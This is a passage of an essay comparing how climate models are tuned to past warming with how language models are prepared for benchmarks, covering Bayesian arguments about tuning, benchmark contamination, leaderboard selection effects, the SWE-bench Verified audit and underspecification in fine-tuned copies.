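Worrall accepts that one dataset can both tune a model and support it if scientists divide the data. Two exact points are enough to fix a line, and any further points test whether the relation is linear. A modeller can similarly use the total warming to set the sensitivity and the timing of the warming to test the model. The 7 K model with strong aerosol cooling failed this test. Steele and Werndl object that dividing the data throws away information, because when measurements are noisy, every point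 helps to estimate the slope. That is true, but a modeller who sets only one number from the total warming loses little information.

### How one record can do both jobs

Steele and Werndl reject the rule that tuning and testing need separate data. They distinguish a family of models, such as all straight lines, from its versions, such as the line with slope 2 and intercept 1. Tuning compares these versions with the data, which also tests them, because versions that fit better gain support over those that fit worse. They expect few people to object to this.

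Worrall's remark raises a harder question, whether the same data can also favour one family over another. They compare straight lines with curves that rise with the square of time, giving each family sixteen versions so that neither has an advantage in flexibility. The probability of the data under a family is the average over its versions, weighted by how plausible each version was before anyone saw the data:

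P(data | family) = sum of P(data | version) × P(version | family).

Two families can differ in this average even if each contains a version that fits perfectly. The nine imaginary climate models described earlier combined sensitivities of 2, 3 and 4.5 K with forcings of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 watts per square metre, and three of them matched a warming of 0.8 K. In a rival family with the same sensitivities but weaker forcings of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 watts per square metre, only one of the nine versions matches, the one with the highest sensitivity and the strongest forcing.

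A team could tune a model from either family to match the observed warming perfectly. But if all the versions in a family are equally plausible at the start, the probability of that warming was 1/3 under the first family and 1/9 under the second. The record therefore favours the strong-forcing family by three to one, and it also shows which versions of each family fit best.

The plausibility of the versions matters too. Suppose scientists had other reasons to assign a sensitivity of 4.5 K a probability of only 0.2. The first family still has a probability of 1/3 of producing the record, because each of its sensitivities has one forcing that matches. The second family matches only at 4.5 K, so its probability falls to 0.2 × 1/3, or 1/15. The record is now five times as probable under the first family as under the second. A match by GFDL's CM3 would likewise have supported the model less, because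 it required an implausible droplet size.

Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in published climate research. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared simple models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They used past temperatures, including those of each hemisphere, to set the sensitivity (between 1 and 5 K) and the aerosol forcing (between 0 and −3 watts per square metre) in both groups. All the versions that fitted best, within the limits of a statistical test, included natural influences and had aerosol forcing no stronger than −1.5. Harvey and Kaufmann thus used the same record to tune the models and to choose between the groups, because the models without natural influences fitted less well even after tuning.

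In their other case, Steele and Werndl consider two simple climate models that Knutti and colleagues published in 2002 and 2003. Knutti and colleagues tuned the sensitivity and the cloud part of the aerosol forcing in both. To match the record, both models needed about the same forcing, between −1.5 and 0.2 watts per square metre, so the record did not favour either. Steele and Werndl argue that if the first model had needed a forcing between −2.7 and −1, the record would have favoured the second, whose values were more plausible beforehand. The preference would have been slight. Knutti and colleagues' starting estimate for this forcing was −1, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a probability of about 0.58 for the range the models did need and 0.46 for the imagined one, a ratio of roughly 1.3.

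Data used for tuning can therefore sometimes support a model, but the Bayesian argument against tuned matches still applies in many actual cases. The 0.95 is the chance that a team ends up with a match, while Steele and Werndl's average is the chance that an untuned version would have matched. To calculate that average, scientists need to know how many versions missed. They can run a simple model thousands of times and count the misses. A centre with a full climate model may try only a few dozen settings, discard most of them and publish one, and few centres have documented what they discarded. Anyone who sees only the published model knows only that the team achieved a match, which is weaker evidence for the model.

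### Three difficulties that separate data would not solve

Steele and Werndl think that many complaints about reusing data are really about other problems, such as the risk that scientists may count the same evidence twice without noticing. They compare this to a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an expensive earring found at the scene of the crime. The detective cannot use the earring again to become more certain, because it is already the reason for the suspicion. In the example above, using the record twice would turn odds of three to one into nine to one.

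Climate scientists could easily make this mistake by taking their starting range from an aerosol estimate like Crutzen and Ramanathan's, which already depends on the observed warming. To avoid it, they would have to ask which forcings and sensitivities would have seemed plausible to someone who did not know the planet had warmed. Worrall finds such judgements extremely hard to make sense of, and Steele and Werndl admit they are controversial.

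Another complaint comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in Science of Doom's *Opinions and Perspectives* (2019). He called the adjustable parts of climate models "fudge factors" and saw no reason to expect them to work in air with more carbon dioxide. If he is right, we cannot use past warming to tell good projections from bad ones, because any projection is compatible with any past record. Setting aside half of the record for testing would not help, since that half would be just as irrelevant to the future.

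Dyson's claim is too strong for global temperature. Feedbacks from water vapour, snow and cloud amplified past warming and will also affect future warming, though not always with the same strength. The temperature record does constrain future warming, but it constrains a combination of sensitivity and forcing, and that combination changes as aerosols decline.

The last difficulty is that the right model may not be on the list. The record favoured the strong-forcing family over its rival by three to one, but it could still count against both. If an unlisted theory would have given the observed warming a probability of 1/2, the strong-forcing family loses support relative to that theory. To say that a model has gained support overall, scientists need at least a rough estimate of how probable the record would be if none of their models were right, which is hard to make for a theory nobody has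 written down.

Climate scientists disagree about whether they know enough to make such an estimate. Those who doubt it point out that models simulate changes in temperature much better than temperature itself, which they get wrong by several degrees in many regions. These scientists suspect that the models leave out processes that will matter more in a warmer world.

### What an untuned success adds

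In *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, Frisch (2014) defends "weak predictivism", the view that a successful prediction sometimes supports a model more than a match its developers built in. He thinks this is true of climate modelling. He argues against both the ban on using tuning data to support a model and Steele and Werndl's view that tuning is just ordinary hypothesis testing.

His reason, given later the same year in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, is that a model can have good features that are hard to detect by inspection. A climate model is a very large program, and nobody can tell from the code whether its parts work together as the real processes do. A successful prediction is a sign that they do. Suppose that 40 per cent of well-built models and 10 per cent of badly built ones would match the record without tuning. An untuned match then multiplies the odds that a model is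 well built by four. If tuning raises the figures to 95 and 90 per cent, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

These numbers are compatible with the Bayesian arithmetic that Steele and Werndl use, and Frisch disagrees with them less than it appears. In a later paper, *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl separate the claim that unused data have a special value from the claim that used data therefore have none, and they call both intuitions too crude. Frisch needs only a version of the first claim. He can accept that a tuned match gives some support, as long as an untuned match would have given more.

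The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes an older explanation of why predictions impress people, from John Maynard Keynes. He thought that a hypothesis not built to fit the data usually had some other support, or nobody would have proposed it, while one built only to fit the data has nothing else in its favour. Climate models have other support because much of each model rests on well-tested physics. Tuning doesn't remove that support, which is much stronger for the equations of fluid motion than for the rule that determines when a cloud rains.

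Clean examples of an untuned match to past warming are hard to find. The E3SM team came fairly close, since it changed nothing after its historical simulations, but its members already knew the record and had worked on earlier models. Most centres fall between the E3SM team's approach and the Hamburg team's deliberate adjustment, so the extra credit Frisch gives to predictions should also be a matter of degree.

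Even a real prediction can succeed for the wrong reason. Song and colleagues' calculation showed that a physical link between cloud feedback and aerosol cooling can make a match more likely with no tuning at all. Two errors linked in this way could offset each other in a model whose developers had never looked at the record. An untuned match therefore rules out the developers' knowledge of the answer as an explanation for the agreement, but it does not rule out offsetting errors.

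### Treating the warming as a constraint

Knutti proposes that modellers treat the twentieth-century global temperature curve like the yearly extent of sea ice or any other observation they consult while developing a model, rather than as a test. On this view, the CMIP3 collection of models already takes the observed warming into account, and its projections describe what may happen given that warming.

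On this reading, we should expect the correlation that Kiehl found. If an observation fixes the combined result of two uncertain quantities but neither one alone, the combinations that match it will be correlated, like the three matching versions among the nine imaginary models. Researchers who fit simple climate models to observations routinely find such correlations and do not regard them as a fault. Knutti asks why they should be a problem in larger models.

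Knutti is right that the correlation is not itself a fault. But if the warming is an input, the match cannot also serve as an independent check. He accepts this and says that the match shows only that the model and its forcings give a consistent explanation of the warming. He adds that a model that reproduces only the global temperature need not be correct.

The case that humans caused most of the recent warming does not depend on that match. Scientists compare the pattern of warming across regions and over time with the patterns that different causes produce in models, scaling each modelled pattern to fit the observations. According to Knutti, natural influences fail to explain the observed pattern even if scientists scale up their effect. The method can work even after scientists subtract the global average trend, the quantity modellers are most likely to have tuned to.

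Knutti also warns against taking his reading too literally. A proper Bayesian analysis would start with a stated range of plausible models and weight each one by how well it fits the observations. The resulting probabilities are called the posterior. The CMIP3 ensemble consists instead of the models that centres happened to have, which Knutti calls an "ensemble of opportunity". There was no agreed starting range, and all the models count equally, though some fit much worse than others.

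The models also share biases and probably do not cover the full range of uncertainty. If they all lack a process, taking the observed warming into account will not add it, and their correlated values of sensitivity and forcing may all be wrong. Knutti's interpretation holds only if such errors have little effect on global temperature. He thinks simple energy balance calculations support this, but concedes it is hard to quantify.

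If he is right that the collection already reflects the observed warming, an analyst who gives extra weight to the models that match it best is using the same record twice. The resulting range of projections will be too narrow to the extent that the centres tuned to that record. The centres tuned to different degrees and seldom said how much, so the analyst has no simple way to correct for this.

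### Agreement about the future

People also cite agreement among models as support for a prediction. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether such agreement shows that the prediction is likely to be true, justifies a significant increase in confidence in it, or makes scientists' claim to have evidence for it more secure. She concluded that, on the arguments she considered, agreement among the climate models of the time did none of these.

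Dethier argues that the problem lies with the hypotheses rather than the models, because agreement is a reliable sign only if the hypotheses exclude one another. Claims that a model is adequate often don't. If one model predicts 2.0 K of warming and another 2.4 K, and the truth is 2.2 K, both are accurate to within half a degree, so support for one is not evidence against the other.

Tuning makes each of Parker's three aims harder to reach. Agreement can show that a prediction is likely to be true only if there is good reason to think the models are reliable on that question, and a match with past warming gives little reason to think so. The imaginary models with sensitivities of 2 K and 4.5 K both matched past warming perfectly, but at most one could be right about the eventual warming.

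Agreement among models increases confidence in a prediction only if the models would be less likely to agree if the prediction were false. Compensation between sensitivity and forcing weakens this condition most for the next few decades, when it still narrows the spread of the projections, as Knutti's experiment with a simpler model showed. Some of the agreement about those decades would therefore exist even if the models were wrong about both sensitivity and forcing.

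A claim to have evidence is more secure when it doesn't depend on any single assumption. Models with different cloud schemes can provide this security, because a mistake in one scheme need not affect the others. But tuning can cause a mistake in one part of the models to produce a mistake in another. Suppose every centre uses a total forcing of 1.8 watts per square metre when the real value is 1.3, and each adjusts its model's sensitivity to match the observed warming. If that warming is 0.7 K, the simple formula gives them all an ECS of about 2.0 K when the real one is about 3.2 K. If they had left their models at the correct sensitivity, the simulations would have warmed nearly 40 per cent too much, which would have revealed the mistake.

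## How do shared benchmarks shape language models?

Climate modellers can change a parameter or choose another aerosol dataset, but they cannot train a model on practice questions, as developers of language models can. Some of this training improves skills that are useful elsewhere, and some only fits the model to the form of the questions, but both kinds raise the score.

### How a benchmark becomes a target

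Developers can start tuning a model to a benchmark before training, when they choose the text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to rank pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too much computing, so the researchers train a simple classifier to recognise documents in the most similar tenth, then keep only the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the text.

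Other developers have tuned their pretraining data less directly. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes three methods, all of which are forms of training on the test task. The makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of text through extensive trials scored on benchmarks. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering, and the makers of Qwen added examples of instructions with responses.

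Reinforcement learning can also serve as practice for benchmarks, because it often uses the same kinds of mathematics and coding problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 training tasks for models that work through a computer's command line. The paper compares these tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for shared wording, near-duplicates and problems with the same meaning. This check can catch contamination, but a training task that passes can still be good practice for the test.

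Developers also save many versions, called checkpoints, of a model during training and choose one to release. Picking the checkpoint with the best score raises the published score without changing any model, and part of the gain is luck. Suppose ten checkpoints would each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly in the long run, and a developer tests them all on 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 83 per cent on average. Checkpoints of one model tend to miss the same questions, so the real effect is smaller.

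Contamination often happens by accident. Developers collect text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers.

A few percentage points can decide which model leads. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on that benchmark of 500 programming tasks rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in about six months. That gain is 30 tasks, so any model that took the lead in that time did so by at most 30 tasks.

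A benchmark may also cover less than its name suggests. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) searched more than 20 collections of benchmarks and found far fewer items about programming in Go than in Python. Developers who tune to programming scores are therefore likely to tune mostly to Python.

### When preparation makes up for ability

In Kiehl's climate models, differences in forcing offset differences in sensitivity. Test preparation can similarly offset differences in ability between language models, so that a weaker model with more preparation ties with a stronger one with less. Suppose two models both score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice science test. One can answer 75 per cent of the questions correctly but loses 15 points because it often fails to reply with the letter of its answer. The other can answer only 65 per cent correctly but has been trained on the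 format and loses 5 points. If both were trained until they lost no points to the format, they would score 75 and 65.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of preparation in 56 pretrained models that had undergone no fine-tuning that their developers had reported. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion adjustable values. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. The researchers compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it, because developers began to report training on the test task at about that time.

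Models score higher when developers spend more computation on pretraining, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the formula

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the computation spent on pretraining, and *r* is the score from random guessing. Models with log *C* below *c* do no better than random guessing, and above *c*, accuracy rises with log *C* at the rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones with the same computation.

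The newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models three times over on the same practice material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from chance.

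The researchers also deliberately created a lead like that of the newer models. They gave a group of older models one round of practice and compared them with the same models without it. The practised models led by about as much as the newer models had, and this lead also disappeared once every model had received the same fine-tuning.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal fine-tuning (points) | Gap after (points) |
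|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models | ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models | HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows come from an experiment on question format. In ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the evaluator normally checks which of four possible answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. In this format, newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. When they removed the list from MMLU, the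 newer models' lead there fell from about 7 points to less than 1.

Memorised test items would not explain this pattern well, since the questions were the same in both forms. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more. The fine-tuning is also unlikely to have overwhelmed every difference between the models, since those with more pretraining still scored higher afterwards and computation predicted their scores better than before.

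Lack of practice can completely hide a model's ability. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing unless their pretraining had used at least about 10²² arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice examples, models pretrained with about a twentieth of that computation also did better than guessing.

The evidence is weaker for mathematics. Six hundred thousand examples may teach a model some mathematics as well as make it familiar with the task, so the older models may have caught up because they learned something new. There is no experiment on GSM8K like the one that separated format from knowledge on MMLU. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of newer models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 performed about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with similar pretraining computation, and the smaller model needs much less computation to run.

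Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

### Equal preparation and equal forcing

Equal fine-tuning serves much the same purpose as Schwartz and colleagues' proposal to give every climate model the same forcing. If every language model has the same preparation, the remaining differences in score come from ability. Equal preparation brought differing language model scores closer together, but equal forcing would make climate models that had agreed on past warming produce different results. The study therefore shows that preparation can strongly affect scores, but not how often preparation and ability offset each other among models that tie.

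A climate modeller can replace one forcing with another, because forcing is an input. Nobody can easily remove practice from a trained language model, so the researchers have to add practice to all the models until more would make little difference. This changes the models. The result is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model, but someone who uses the model as released gets the performance it had before the added practice.

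Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the method on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model separately for each benchmark. They used Kendall's τ (tau) to measure how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 76 per cent of pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88 per cent after it.

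Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from uneven preparation. But two of the three researchers had worked on the earlier study, and the largest models had only 14 billion parameters. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example because it failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. The result may not hold for tests where practice helps less.

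The choice of training examples can also change a model's benchmark score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, varied by over 16 per cent depending on the collection.

Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no separate training set. They first use reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer to teach the model the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards its most common answer without ever using the correct ones. To check that the model was not just adapting to those questions, they trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same.

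They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and to several versions that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After all the models received the same extra training, the average gap almost disappeared. Only a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

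Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity. Their experiment does not settle the matter, because reinforcement learning also produced several of the fine-tuned versions and may have taught the original model the same skill they had. But the DeepSeek version kept its lead, which shows that the method leaves some differences in place. A gap that remains after it is therefore good evidence of a real difference in ability.

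### New questions and missing scenarios

With contamination, a high score may not reflect any ability. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* using HELM-lite, a public collection of ten tests, or scenarios, that range from law to translation. They trained six old and very small models on the test items of nine scenarios, then tested each model on all ten.

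One of these models had 69 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When OpenBookQA, a science test, was left out of its training, it beat the best model on the public leaderboard in all nine scenarios it had trained on. It scored 88.5 per cent on MMLU, compared with 80.9 for the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On OpenBookQA it scored 0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.2. Guessing among the four options would have scored about 25 per cent, so the model had not learned to answer a new multiple-choice test in the required form.

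Hasan and colleagues describe their experiment as a deliberate worst case. It shows that a model can earn nine excellent scores without having any general ability, but not that this is common. Commercial models have far more ability to begin with, and their developers have no reason to train them on test items until the models lose all their other abilities.

A newly written version of a familiar test is a better guide to ordinary practice. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. No model could have seen these problems in training, so a model that had memorised GSM8K should have done worse on the new set.

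Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, scored lower on the new problems, with the largest drops about 8 percentage points. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored almost the same on both sets, so memorised items explained little of their score on this test.

GSM1k does not contradict the findings of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, because a fresh copy of a benchmark detects contamination but not training on the test task. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of school mathematics problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, because they contain the same kind of problem. Neither set measures whether that training also helps with a different kind of mathematics.

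### Private trials on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website run by the organisation LMArena, seems harder to tune to because it has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula also used to rank players in games. It gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

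P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site without having to publish every score. They counted 27 from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4's release. Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard.

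If a company publishes only its highest score, chance tends to push that score above the model's true strength. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. With a 38-point lead, the higher-ranked model should win only about 55 per cent of the votes between the two.

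LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. The margins for the two different versions also overlap slightly. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise, and on a crowded leaderboard a little of it can move a model up several places.

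The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that these numbers depend entirely on how much the simulated versions varied, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, based on Arena votes, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each gave a gain of about 11 points. LMArena adds that the gain fades as new visitors vote on the released model.

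Another note from LMArena, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates luck from real differences between versions. If a company tests several versions and releases the one that people like best, the leaderboard is working as intended. This is a fair reply to the charge that the scores are wrong. However, new votes correct only for luck. They come from the same kinds of visitors making the same kinds of requests, so they cannot show whether a version that does well in the Arena is also better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer in one sample of 33,000 conversations from the site.

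Companies can also train on the requests that visitors send to their models. Visitors repeated 7.3 per cent of the December 2024 requests word for word the following month. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model on equal amounts of material, of which 0, 30 or 70 per cent came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena requests, with another language model as the judge. The copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of comparisons with a rival model, respectively. Their MMLU scores were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the large gain on Arena requests did not carry over to general knowledge.

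LMArena objects that ArenaHard is not the Arena, because people don't vote on it. Singh and colleagues had already addressed this by noting that its rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with those from human votes. However, that figure describes models in general and may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena requests. The flat MMLU scores are also limited evidence, since few people would expect a model to learn more facts from chat requests. The experiment does show that training on a modest amount of Arena data can greatly improve results on similar requests, even though the exact requests keep changing.

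LMArena denies favouring large companies and says its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena also planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and kept 500. It soon became a standard measure of models' progress in programming.

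On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Progress had slowed, and the company had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the problem report, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

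Those faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge, an excellent programmer could score no more than about 84 per cent, and the best models had already scored 80.9 per cent.

Some models had memorized parts of the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. Given only one task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair, including the line numbers. The three models come from competing companies but had evidently trained on some of the same public code.

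GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning includes a parameter that the hidden tests require but the problem report doesn't mention, and the software release that introduced it. OpenAI does not show that the model used such knowledge to solve all 31. But those tasks make up 6.2 points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months, so leaked details could account for differences as large as those between successive top-scoring models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

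OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. The best score there rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair can pass, while others check for requirements the model was never given. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed some of the broken ones.

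## Do language models with equal scores behave alike elsewhere?

Two language models can get equal scores on a benchmark because the less able one had more training on similar tasks, and we would then expect their results to differ on other tasks. But models can also differ on other tasks after exactly the same benchmark training.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed this with BERT, an early Google language model. They fine-tuned 100 copies on the same examples. The copies started with the same pretrained values and differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

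The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On the target test, called MNLI, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies HANS, a test of whether a model uses grammar. When one MNLI sentence implies another, the two tend to share many words, so a model can do well by comparing words and ignoring their order. HANS includes pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, where random guessing would score 50 per cent, the best copy scored 66 per cent and the worst scored 0.

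| Test | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the target) | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| HANS: misleading phrase such as "by the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| HANS: misleading relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| HANS: passive read as active | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Many of the copies diverged on HANS even though they matched closely on MNLI, both in total score and question by question. Two copies that each score 84 per cent on MNLI could disagree on as many as 32 per cent of the questions if they missed entirely different ones, but these copies disagreed on only 7 per cent. They also shared an error, as all of them failed almost completely on passive sentences.

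This off-target disagreement arose because using grammar and comparing words lead to the same answer on most MNLI questions, so training could settle on either method. It did not come from compensation.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that did fairly well on the word-overlap questions lie in one "basin", a region of parameter values where the training error stays low, and those that failed lie in another. Training had therefore produced two separate solutions to the same task.

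### Training that leaves behaviour undetermined

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such results in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They compare this to having more unknowns than equations. Similarly, past warming cannot determine both a climate model's sensitivity and its forcing.

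When a task is underspecified, a sound model may score as well as any other, but the training procedure cannot distinguish it from the others. A different problem arises when the target rewards a mistake. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks improved its score, so we would expect retrained copies to use them too and all fail on unmarked skin. Researchers can tell the two problems apart by retraining with different random numbers and checking whether the failures vary.

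D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each result 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on MNLI, and their MNLI scores barely predicted how they ranked on HANS (a correlation of 0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.14 to 0.27). MNLI scores were better predictors of performance on sentences with spelling mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.4.

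Models trained by the same procedure also differed in how closely they followed gender stereotypes. All of them scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on a test of which person a pronoun refers to. D'Amour and colleagues then gave them sentences that named one of two people by profession, and measured how closely each model's choices matched the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although the grammar of each sentence was enough to determine the answer.

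Image models showed the same pattern. The accuracy of fifty copies of one network had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test.

These were small models, each fine-tuned for one task. Companies now train on far more varied material and adjust many kinds of behaviour directly, which should leave less of their models' behaviour undetermined. But competing models differ in their data, size and training methods, not just in their random numbers.

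### How much two equal scores can hide

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The number of questions that only one of them gets right could be anywhere from 0, if they miss the same 20, to 40, if their misses don't overlap. If their misses are independent, we would expect about 100 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32.

Two models with the same accuracy *a*, above one half, can disagree on at most a fraction 2(1 − *a*) of a benchmark's questions. At 98 per cent accuracy, that is 4 per cent. Models with equally high scores must therefore agree on most of the benchmark, but their scores don't limit how often they disagree on other questions.

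Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared 1,348 openly available models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97 and 64.85 per cent, a difference of seven answers. OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in the right order, and Smaug at working out the order of three objects from clues.

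Another pair of models had nearly equal totals but often differed on which questions they got right. A version of Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 answered 3,239. On 2,158 questions, more than a third of the total, exactly one of them was right, Phi on 1,086 and the Llama model on 1,072. Phi scored 92 per cent on adjective order, compared with 56 for the Llama model, but 21.6 per cent on recognising geometric shapes, compared with 55.6.

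Two models with nearly equal scores can disagree on every question. One set of 250 puzzles asks whether a person is telling the truth, and the right answer is "yes" for 122 and "no" for 128. The model BgGPT got every "yes" puzzle right and every "no" puzzle wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. They would have got the same scores, 49 and 51 per cent, by giving one answer every time, so the scores here don't measure reasoning ability.

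To separate such habits from other differences, Luo and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ + β − *d* + δ.

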